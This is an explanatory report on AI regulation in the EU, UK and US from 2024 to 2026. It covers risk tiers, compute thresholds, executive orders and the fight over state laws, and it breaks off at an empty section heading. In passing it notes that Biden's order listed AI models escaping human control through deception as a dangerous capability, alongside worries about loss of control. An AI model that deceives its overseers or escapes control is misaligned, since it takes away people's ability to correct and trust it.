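# AI governance in the UK, the EU and the United States since 2024: risk-based rules, international forums and the change in US policy

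## What risk-based AI regulation is, and who makes the rules

AI governance is the mix of laws, official guidance, international agreements and company promises that governments and firms use to limit the harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it in Europe and North America takes a risk-based approach, in which the duties on whoever builds or uses an AI system grow with the harm the system could do. For example, a spam filter carries almost no duties, while software that ranks job applicants carries many.

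In 2024 the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States under President Joe Biden all described their AI policies as risk-based, and worked together through international summits and a network of government testing institutes. President Donald Trump took office in January 2025, revoked much of the US policy and opposed new international AI bodies. The EU has since postponed some of its rules and the UK has put off an AI bill. In June 2026 the US government resumed testing the most capable models before release, on a voluntary basis. It is hard to establish whether the change in US policy caused the delays in Europe, even though they came after it.

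### Three meanings of "risk-based"

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions). Few people dispute this definition, but governments differ over what they classify by risk.

Risk-based rules can sort AI systems by how they are used. Under the AI Act, a language model can summarise a meeting without any special duties, but the same model brings heavy duties once a company builds it into software that screens CVs. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels, from banned practices down to uses with no duties. Legislators did most of this sorting in advance by listing sensitive areas, so a company must first check whether its product falls in one. That can be hard. The appliedAI Institute for Europe examined more than 100 AI systems and classed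 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but could not place the other 40%, according to *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025). The institute was working from a draft of the law, so the unclear share may be smaller today. The classification matters because a system just inside the high-risk category faces a long list of duties, while one just outside faces few or none. The legal scholar Kaminski (2023) warned of such "cliff effects" in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, while the Act was still a draft.

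A model that can write code, translate contracts and answer medical questions has no single use by which to classify it. Governments therefore sort such models by capability, on the theory that the most capable ones could do the most damage, whatever their buyers intend. The EU does this for its top tier of models, and since June 2026 the US government has also used capability to choose which models to test.

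The oldest meaning concerns the regulators' own effort: inspectors have limited time and should spend it where the danger is greatest. The idea became popular in Britain in the 1990s, as Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, recounts, when politicians thought that over-regulation was holding industry back. Fry takes from the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin a list of what such a regulator has to do:

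1. decide to whom or what the risk exists;
2. decide how much of it is tolerable;
3. assess the risk;
4. put firms or activities into categories;
5. tie those categories to staff, inspections and enforcement.

One form of risk-based regulation directs official scrutiny to where the risk seems greatest. EU meat inspection roughly follows this approach. An animal that shows signs of a public health risk gets a further examination, and the rest pass through faster. A regulator can work this way without a new law or categories that companies can look up. British AI policy relies on this approach, since existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields. Kaminski traces the approach to the Hampton Report, a 2005 review of British inspection and enforcement, and says the AI Act also developed from it, because the Act's tiers help decide where official scrutiny goes.

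She adds a usage that matters for the United States. Under the voluntary framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, companies manage risk internally and continuously, and no official sorts AI systems into risk categories. She points out that tools with the same name can have quite different purposes. An agreement among governments to be "risk-based" therefore commits them to rather little. The term can mean a list in a statute in the EU, a regulator's priorities in the UK and a company's own procedures in the US. A government can abandon priorities or procedures far more easily than a statutory list.

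### Frontier models, general-purpose models and training compute

EU law defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can do many different tasks competently and that other firms can build into their own products. The model is the trained core of an AI system, such as a chatbot or a CV screener. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and AI systems.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, so the models that count as frontier change constantly. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the UK's AI minister, described frontier models as increasingly able to act on their own, use digital tools and finish long tasks with little human involvement. It cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which found that the length of cyber tasks these models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since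 late 2024. At that rate, the length grows about twelvefold in eighteen months. A rule written for the frontier models of 2024 could easily miss important features of 2026 models.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. EU rules use two thresholds. Above 10^23 FLOP, a model that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, normally counts as general-purpose. Above 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times more, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, the EU's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to reach 10^25, while ten thousand such chips would take about twelve days.

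Compute is a proxy for capability that a developer can estimate before a model exists, whereas testing requires a model to test. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or of learning that a model will reach it. The developer may then argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Both provisions exist because compute can overstate or understate capability, and a well-trained small model may outperform a poorly trained large one. The threshold also stays fixed until the Commission changes it, so as the most advanced models improve, it will tend to catch more models every year, including some that are no longer among the most advanced.

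### Whose risks count

The main objection to risk-based regulation is that much of it depends on choices rather than measurement. Somebody has to decide whose harm counts, how much of it is tolerable and which harms are too vague to list, and describing these decisions in terms of risk makes them look technical.

Kaminski cites work on two conflicting ways to measure whether an algorithm is fair. An employer using an algorithm for hiring may therefore have to choose between them, and engineering can't determine which is right. The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to private standards bodies, which in Kaminski's view puts contested policy decisions in private hands. She also argues that risk regulation tends to fix a technology so that people can use it, and seldom starts from the possibility that they should not. In her view, it also deals poorly with harms that are hard to quantify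 and typically provides no compensation to the people harmed.

Evidence from US state politics supports this. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that when state committees took up algorithmic bias, they reduced it to a requirement for risk assessments and passed over the question of how to define bias. The paper also describes scholars who would instead begin by asking what evidence of benefit justifies spreading the technology at all. Fry raises a different doubt, that for some AI systems nobody can calculate the probability of harm, so "uncertainty" is a better word than "risk". This doubt seems to me hardest to answer for frontier models, which have little history to base estimates on.

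Defenders of risk-based regulation usually reply that every regulator with a limited budget sets priorities, and that written categories at least let people see and challenge them. They also point out that the alternative is to rely on lawsuits. Even Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, a sceptical piece, concedes that lawsuits are poorly suited to AI harms, because these tend to be systemic and large in scale, their causes are hard to prove, and some have not happened yet. The method also does not always assume that a technology will go ahead, since the AI Act bans nine practices outright. These are good arguments against leaving AI to the courts. They are a weaker response to the concern about hidden choices, because publishing a category does not explain why legislators drew it where they did. Much therefore depends on who draws the categories and who can change them.

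### How binding each instrument is

The table runs roughly from the most binding instrument to the least.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | How it comes undone |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | Governments, companies and individuals across the EU | The European Parliament and the Council pass an amending law, or the EU's Court of Justice annuls it |
| UK statute | Everyone within its scope | Parliament passes another statute |
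| Treaty | States that have ratified it | A state withdraws under the treaty's terms |
| US executive order | Federal agencies | A president revokes it, Congress overrides it or a court blocks it |
| UK government guidance | Nobody directly, unless a statute gives it force | Ministers or the regulator withdraw it |
| Summit declaration | Nobody in law | A government stops acting on it |
| Voluntary company commitment | Normally nobody in law | The company drops it |

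An EU regulation needs no national law to take effect, and people can rely on it directly in national courts (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, 2026). Changing a regulation takes time even when the EU institutions want the change. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, on 19 November 2025. According to the tracker Digital Policy Alert, the institutions reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council adopted the law on 29 June. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, about eight months after the proposal (White & Case, law firm briefing, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). In the United States, Trump needed only his own signature to revoke Biden's main AI order, which he did on his first day in office.

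An executive order can impose duties on companies if it draws on a statute. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results. But that requirement depended on the order, which a president can revoke without Congress.

A treaty does not bind a state until that state ratifies it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024, but no signatory had ratified it by March 2026, Golpayegani and colleagues report. Texts from the G20 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are political commitments and create no legal duty for companies.

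Whether a rule is legally binding is a poor guide to how much it matters in practice, though. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are not binding, and the Code of Practice, which developers can use to show that they meet the AI Act's duties, is voluntary. Yet the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines and focuses on whether signatories keep to the Code, so the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* treats the two documents as the most authoritative interpretation of the Act short of a court ruling. Regulators can also enforce a binding law leniently. The AI Office promised that, for the first year after the duties began in August 2025, it would treat signatories who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Anyone who wants to soften European rules can therefore seek lighter enforcement without needing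 the vote that a change to the text requires.

### The bodies that recur

- The European Commission is the EU's executive: it proposes EU laws and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.
- The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises those models, and in law it is not a separate agency.
- The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran AI policy until July 2026, when the government merged it into the business department; responsibility for AI now sits in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet and the Cabinet Office, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank.
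- The US Commerce Department houses NIST and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models.
- The White House drafts the president's executive orders and sets federal AI policy, which CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a Brussels think tank's study, describes as moving towards state influence over the whole AI industry.

### Timeline

- 1–2 November 2023: AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, UK
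- 21–22 May 2024: AI Seoul Summit
- 1 August 2024: EU AI Act enters into force
- November 2024: International Network of AI Safety Institutes launches
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's AI order
- 10–11 February 2025: AI Action Summit in Paris
- February 2026: AI Impact Summit in New Delhi
- June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409
- 27 July 2026: Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force
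- 2 August 2026: Commission's power to fine general-purpose model developers begins
- 30 November 2026: UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls for lasting human control of AI
- 14–15 December 2026: G20 leaders' summit due in Miami

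## How the EU, the UK and the Biden administration regulated AI by risk in 2024

At the end of 2024 the EU had a statute on AI, the UK had a white paper (a statement of government policy with no legal force) and the United States had an executive order. The EU statute had by far the most legal force, but none of its duties on companies applied until February 2025. Of the three, only the US government could already require developers of frontier models to hand over their safety test results.

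### The AI Act as the EU passed it

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) splits responsibility between providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them in their work. Most duties fall on providers. A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. For example, a company that repurposes a general chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

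The table lists the Act's categories and the dates legislators set in 2024. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) later moved some of those dates.

| Category | Example | Main duties | Maximum fine | Start date set in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Inferring pupils' emotions at school | Nobody may sell or use them | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | February 2025 |
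| General-purpose models | A large language model | Document the model, follow copyright law | €15 million or 3% | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | A model above 10^25 FLOP | Also test it, reduce its risks, report incidents | €15 million or 3% | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed areas | CV-screening software | Manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight | €15 million or 3% | August 2026 |
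| Systems with transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that AI is involved | €15 million or 3% | August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | AI in a medical device | As for the listed areas | €15 million or 3% | August 2027 |

The maximum is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for small and medium-sized companies, although the 2024 text did not apply the lower maximum to them under the rules for general-purpose models.

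The Act originally banned eight practices. In 2026 the EU added a ninth, which covers "nudification" apps and AI that generates child abuse material, according to the European Commission. Several of the original bans have exceptions. Employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use AI to predict from a personality profile alone that somebody will commit a crime, but they may use it to support a human assessment that is already based on facts. They may use live facial recognition in public places only to look for abduction victims and missing people, to prevent an attack, or to find suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime. They also need a national law that permits it and approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can request that approval up to 24 hours after they start.

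An AI system counts as high-risk if it is part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law. It also counts if its intended use appears in Annex III, a list covering eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
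- courts and elections

A provider can decide for itself that a system on the list is harmless, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task or tidies up work that a person has finished. The provider writes down its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. This exemption never covers a system that profiles people.

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within its eight areas. To add one, it must weigh eleven criteria, including how easily people can opt out, whether the outcome is reversible, how much power the deployer has over them and how large the benefits are. This partly answers the complaint that risk categories hide political choices, because the criteria are public and cover more than the size of the harm. However, legislators did not have to apply them to the original list.

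Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to work through roughly these steps:

1. identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level;
2. check the training data for gaps and likely biases;
3. write technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
4. design the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it;
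5. test its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
6. assess whether it meets all these requirements, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, the EU's general sign of product conformity;
7. register it in the EU database, if it is on the Annex III list.

In seven of the eight areas, the provider carries out step 6 alone and must keep the paperwork for ten years in case a national authority asks for it. Only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. The provider also makes the first judgment about which risks are acceptable. This self-assessment resembles American risk management more than the Act's reputation suggests. The main difference is that an EU provider has to do it and can be fined for doing it badly.

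The transparency duties apply to some systems whether or not they are high-risk. Providers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious. Providers of generative AI must also mark its output in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. They must also disclose when text on matters of public interest is AI-written, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

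The rules for general-purpose models came late in the negotiations. The European Parliament added general-purpose AI to its version of the law in June 2023, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy that also covers the EU's. Negotiators then created a further category for models with systemic risk and set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, which only a handful of models exceeded at the time.

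Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model openly are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Above the 10^25 threshold, providers must also evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it behave dangerously). They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

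The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by itself unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. It had not changed it by July 2026, when the European Commission's *Article 51*, an updated copy of the rule, still gave the original figure.

The AI Office enforces only the rules on general-purpose models, and national authorities police AI systems.

The Act also set more lenient rules for products already on the market. Under the original rules, a high-risk system on the market before August 2026 was covered only if its design changed significantly after that date, although systems for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 regardless. General-purpose models released before August 2025 had until August 2027 to comply.

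### The UK's five principles

The British government published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, in March 2023. It set no risk tiers and no compute threshold. Instead, it gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful outcome

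Each regulator decides what a principle such as fairness requires in its own field and which uses of AI deserve its attention. For instance, the medicines regulator looks at AI in medical devices, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) looks at AI that uses personal data. The government gave regulators no new powers for this and did not give the principles legal force, though it said it expected to legally require regulators to take account of them at some later point. Companies' duties therefore came from existing laws on matters such as discrimination, data protection and product safety.

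The approach was risk-based in how it directed regulators' effort. Ritchie and colleagues report that in a policy paper of July 2022 the government had asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns" rather than hypothetical or low ones, and to try guidance and voluntary measures first. One advantage of this arrangement is that a regulator that knows hospitals or banks can judge a tool in its setting. Another is that nobody has to argue about whether a product fits a definition that legislators wrote years earlier.

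The UK's approach works less well where no regulator is responsible. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had chaired the House of Lords committee on AI, told Parliament that the policy amounted to "toothless exhortation" and left AI development unregulated wherever no regulator existed. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that regulators lacked money and AI expertise and coordinated poorly. The government had admitted in 2021 that regulators might contradict each other or overlap. Four regulators, covering communications, competition, data and finance, had formed a forum in 2020 partly to avoid this.

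Frontier models were the largest gap, since no British regulator was responsible for supervising their development. The white paper called specific action on foundation models (roughly, what the EU calls general-purpose models) premature. Later in 2023 the government set up what is now the AI Security Institute with £100 million. The institute could test a model only if the developer agreed to give access. By February 2024 ministers were predicting that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable models, but they still proposed none. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 had promised such rules but had not published a bill by the end of the year.

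### Biden's order, the NIST framework and the budget-office rules

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Most of the order assigned federal agencies tasks with deadlines. The part that affected private companies most directly concerned "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as models with at least tens of billions of parameters (numbers adjusted during training) that could perform well at seriously dangerous tasks. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

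Using the Defense Production Act, the order required developers of these models to report to the government on

- training that they were doing or planning, and how they protected it;
- who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to find a model's dangerous abilities and flaws.

The order also set provisional compute thresholds, which the Commerce Department could replace. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size running at full speed would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

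The order set no safety standard that a model had to meet. A developer could report alarming test results and then release the model legally. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but had not finalized it by the end of the year.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, was the American document closest to the risk-management duties in the AI Act. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" means deciding who in the organisation is responsible for AI risks, and "map" means describing where a system will operate and whom it could affect. "Measure" means testing and tracking the risks, and "manage" means deciding which to treat first and how. NIST added a companion for generative AI in July 2024, as Biden's order had instructed.

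The framework is voluntary, but the order could have made parts of it binding. It directed the Department of Homeland Security to build the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power and water. Agencies with authority over those industries were then to take steps towards making the guidelines mandatory. Trump ended this process when he revoked the order.

Rules for the government's own use of AI went further. In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum listing uses of AI that it presumed to affect people's safety or rights. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to put minimum safeguards in place for these uses, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. The safeguards included an impact assessment, testing in realistic conditions, continued monitoring and, where rights were at stake, checks for discrimination and a way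 to have a human reconsider decisions. An agency that could not comply had to stop using the system. The memorandum was the closest US equivalent to the EU's high-risk list, because officials sorted uses in advance and attached duties to them. It bound only federal agencies and excluded intelligence agencies and national security systems.

### A CV-screening tool

Suppose that a software company sells a tool that reads CVs, scores each applicant and shows an employer the best twenty.

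In the EU, Annex III lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Scoring applicants from their personal data is profiling, so the seller cannot avoid the seven steps by claiming that the tool only prepares a decision for a human recruiter. An employer that buys the tool must assign a competent person to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool. Public bodies, but not normally private employers, must also assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Under the original timetable, these rules were to apply from August 2026, and a tool sold to private employers before then could stay outside them until its design changed significantly.

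A British company could use the same tool without anyone classifying it. If the tool disadvantaged women or disabled applicants without good reason, the employer could be liable under the Equality Act 2010. Data protection law restricted decisions made without human involvement, and the ICO could investigate and fine companies that broke it. Three of the five principles (transparency, fairness and contestability) were directly relevant to hiring, but a rejected applicant could not sue an employer for ignoring them. Applicants who suspected discrimination usually had to bring a claim after the decision, often without knowing how the tool had scored them.

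In the United States, the rules for using an AI hiring tool depended on who was hiring and where. Federal law already prohibited discrimination in hiring, with or without software, but Congress had passed no general law on AI. Private employers could choose whether to follow the NIST framework. Federal agencies had less freedom to use the tool because OMB listed pre-employment screening among the uses presumed to affect rights. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes a city law and a state law that partly fill the gap in federal law. New York City prohibits employers from using automated hiring tools that have not had an independent bias audit within the past year. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that requires developers and deployers to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, but it had not taken effect by the end of that year.

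New York's audit is stricter than the AI Act in one respect, because the auditor must be independent, while the EU lets the seller of a hiring tool do its own assessment. But the Act covers far more, including documentation, human oversight and security, and applies in every member state.

### A model with 400 billion parameters

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that such models process. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, was about this size.

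Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, produce the model's prediction, and about four more work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. The total is therefore

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is 3.6 times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the US one. With the same number of parameters, the model would have crossed the EU threshold after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens and the US threshold after about 42 trillion.

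Under the AI Act, a developer may have to notify the Commission before training starts, since developers normally plan the amount of training data in advance and so know that the model will pass 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer then has all the duties for models with systemic risk, even if it publishes the weights, as Meta did. But the developer of a model released in 2024 had until August 2027 to comply.

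Under Biden's order, the same model fell below the provisional threshold, so the developer did not have to report it or its test results. The developer would have had to report its computing cluster only if the cluster had about 100,000 chips performing 10^15 operations a second each, far more than a training run of this size needs. The UK had no threshold, and the AI Security Institute could test the model if the developer agreed.

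The two thresholds had different purposes and were not competing estimates of where danger begins. The US order was aimed at systems more advanced than any that existed in 2023, as Ritchie and colleagues point out, while the EU threshold already covered some models on the market. They also cite an estimate that the compute used for the most capable models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, compute grows tenfold, the difference between the two thresholds, in around 20 months. Frontier developers in 2024 could therefore expect to cross the US threshold fairly soon. The gap mattered most for models somewhat behind the frontier, whose developers would have had duties in the EU but none in the United States.

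### The EU-US Trade and Technology Council

The EU and the United States could have tried to close such gaps through the Trade and Technology Council, which they set up in 2021 mainly to settle trade disputes early and coordinate on technology. Senior ministers and European commissioners met six times, and officials did the detailed work between meetings. The council could not make law, and its conclusions were not binding on either side.

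In December 2022 the EU and the US published a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk management. Expert groups then worked on common terms, technical standards and ways to track AI risks. The first list of shared definitions, covering 65 terms, came out in May 2023. The EU and the US also produced a joint study of AI's effects on work, with hiring as one of its cases.

At the council's last meeting, in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, the EU and the US reaffirmed that both took a risk-based approach and released an updated list of terms. They also agreed to start a dialogue between the EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute on benchmarks, risks and technical trends. They did not try to agree on a common threshold or list of high-risk uses, or on mutual recognition of assessments. A company that had followed the NIST framework carefully would have had useful material for its EU paperwork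 but would still have had to complete the EU procedure.

### How much the three governments shared

The AI Act and Biden's order define a floating-point operation in the same words, about thirty of them, but set thresholds that differ by a factor of ten. This is a fair example of transatlantic cooperation in 2024, when officials had agreed on what to count but not on how much of it should trigger a duty.

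The EU, the Biden administration and British ministers were also worried about frontier models. The preamble to the AI Act lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control among possible systemic risks, and the American order names the same dangers. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in October 2023 that the companies building frontier models were the only ones testing them, and that governments should not leave them to assess their own work.

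All three relied on testing but gave the work to different people. EU law makes developers test their models and lets the Commission check. The US order required developers to report red-teaming results and told NIST to write guidance on how to do it. In Britain, government scientists at the AI Safety Institute tested models that companies chose to share. The institute could find problems that a developer had missed, but it had no power to act on them. The Commission can demand information and fine companies, but these rules did not yet apply in 2024.

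The three approaches differed most in legal force. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, the legal scholar Smuha contrasts the EU's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that most other regulators issued. This contrast does not quite fit the United States, where the reporting duty was binding while it lasted. Faveri and colleagues overlook that duty when they describe Biden's order as a set of policies for the government's own use of AI. For everything else that private companies did with AI, Smuha's description fits both the US and the UK.

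### The UK and the EU had already parted

The UK and the EU already differed over AI regulation in 2024, before the Trump administration changed US policy. Ritchie and colleagues trace the difference to well before ChatGPT. In 2018 both talked mainly about the economic benefits of AI, but the EU's plan already called for a regulatory framework to protect fundamental rights, while the House of Lords committee on AI thought existing regulation was enough.

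The gap widened after Boris Johnson became prime minister in 2019. His government wanted economic gains from Brexit and saw lighter technology rules as one of them. The EU set out its plans for AI in a February 2020 white paper and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Three months later the British technology secretary, Oliver Dowden, presented a "pro-innovation" plan for digital regulation as an opportunity created by Brexit. Britain's 2023 white paper made much the same argument. Britain had chosen to regulate the use of AI through existing bodies almost two years before Trump returned to office.

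Ritchie and his co-authors work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and argue for a new British regulator of frontier models, so they have a stake in how people interpret this history. But their dates and documents are public, and the sequence is hard to dispute. US pressure after January 2025 cannot explain why the UK never copied the AI Act.

On frontier models, however, the British position moved closer to the EU's during 2024. The Conservatives predicted that binding rules would come, and Labour then promised to write them. If American policy changed the UK's course at all, it is more likely to have affected those rules than the UK's approach to CV-screening tools or medical devices.

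## How US federal policy changed under Trump

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, a few hours after taking office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders. The revocation ended frontier developers' duty to report to the government.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave advisers 180 days to write an action plan. It also required agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. It set no rules for companies. Vice President JD Vance repeated the administration's message at a summit in Paris that February. Some of Biden's policy survived the review. NIST's voluntary risk framework remained in use, and the government's model-testing institute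 continued under a new name, CAISI.

### What survived in the rules for federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House budget office, OMB, replaced its 2024 memorandum on federal use of AI. The new version merged the "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" categories into one, "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The 2024 memorandum used almost the same test.

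| | 2024 memorandum | 2025 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for safeguards | December 2024 | April 2026 |
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Impact assessment | Required | Required |
| Monitoring and human oversight | Required | Required |
| Discrimination | Agencies must look for it and reduce it | No separate duty, but the impact assessment covers civil rights |
| Human review of harmful decisions | Required in most cases | Required in most cases |
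| Telling people that AI counted against them | Required where rights are at stake | Dropped |
| Letting people opt out of AI | Required where practicable | Dropped |
| Systems that fail the rules | Agency stops using them or grants a waiver | Agency stops using them or grants a waiver |

The Trump administration largely kept the part of Biden's policy that most resembled the EU's high-risk list, so a federal agency that wants to screen job applicants with software must still test the tool and assess its effects first. But applicants are now less likely to find out that the software marked them down, which makes it harder for them to use their right to a human review. The 2025 memorandum also exempts small pilot projects.

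In July 2025, Trump added a new purchasing condition, ordering agencies not to buy language models with built-in ideological bias. The order regulates the content of a model's answers, which the 2024 rules did not.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published the action plan on 23 July 2025, which proposed more than 90 measures on innovation, infrastructure and international policy. Under the plan, agencies were to find and remove regulations that hindered AI, and to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend discretionary funding. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework.

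The plan's first main aim abroad was to sell allies complete packages of American technology, from chips to models and applications, so that they would not buy from China. The second was for American diplomats to oppose burdensome rules, vague codes of conduct and Chinese influence in international bodies, including the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the G20. Biden's officials had helped write several of these codes.

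The plan also asked CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The administration already wanted government testing, then, almost a year before the June 2026 order. It had objected to Biden's compulsory reports and to his broader view of what counts as a risk.

### The order against state AI laws

States had meanwhile passed their own AI laws, and Republicans in Congress tried to block them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt failed in December. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, preemption replaces state laws with a federal one, while a moratorium suspends the states' authority for a time and need not put anything in its place.

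Opponents objected to losing the state laws when Congress had offered so little to replace them. One opponent, writing in Tech Policy Press, described the December attempt at preemption as the latest part of a campaign that large technology companies had waged since California's 2020 privacy law. The writer also defended states as places to try out new rules.

Trump then acted alone. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order that sought, in words WLF (2026), the free-market Washington Legal Foundation, quotes from it, a "minimally burdensome national standard". A president cannot override a state law by executive order, so this one relied on indirect methods:

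- The Justice Department set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department was to list the state laws it considered onerous, and to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them.
- The federal communications and trade regulators were to consider whether rules of their own could override state ones.
- White House advisers were to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI laws but leave some matters to the states, including child safety.

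The order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which would cover private hiring tools, and said it might force AI models to give false results. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit against the law by Elon Musk's company xAI, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). A legal analysis on JD Supra calls the outcome "managed conflict", in which states keep their authority in theory while federal agencies increasingly insist that existing law is enough.

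The White House sent Congress its legislative framework on 20 March 2026. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) predicted that it would face the disputes that had stalled action for years, chiefly over how to protect children online and whether to preempt state laws.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the cancelled order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) reported that within a month the White House was considering a formal role for the government in vetting new models. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but have no power to block them. Defense One (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, another model with strong hacking skills, added to the concern.

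Trump was due to sign an order in late May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) quotes him telling reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it." PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that he worried the policy could make the United States lose its technological lead.

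The main change between the draft and the final order was to shorten the government's review from 90 days to 30. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, helped persuade Trump to wait and dropped his opposition once the review was shorter. The length of the review matters to frontier developers because, at the five-month doubling time AISI measured for cyber tasks, a model held back for 90 days would fall more than half a doubling behind its competitors.

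Trump signed the shorter version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

### How Order 14409 works

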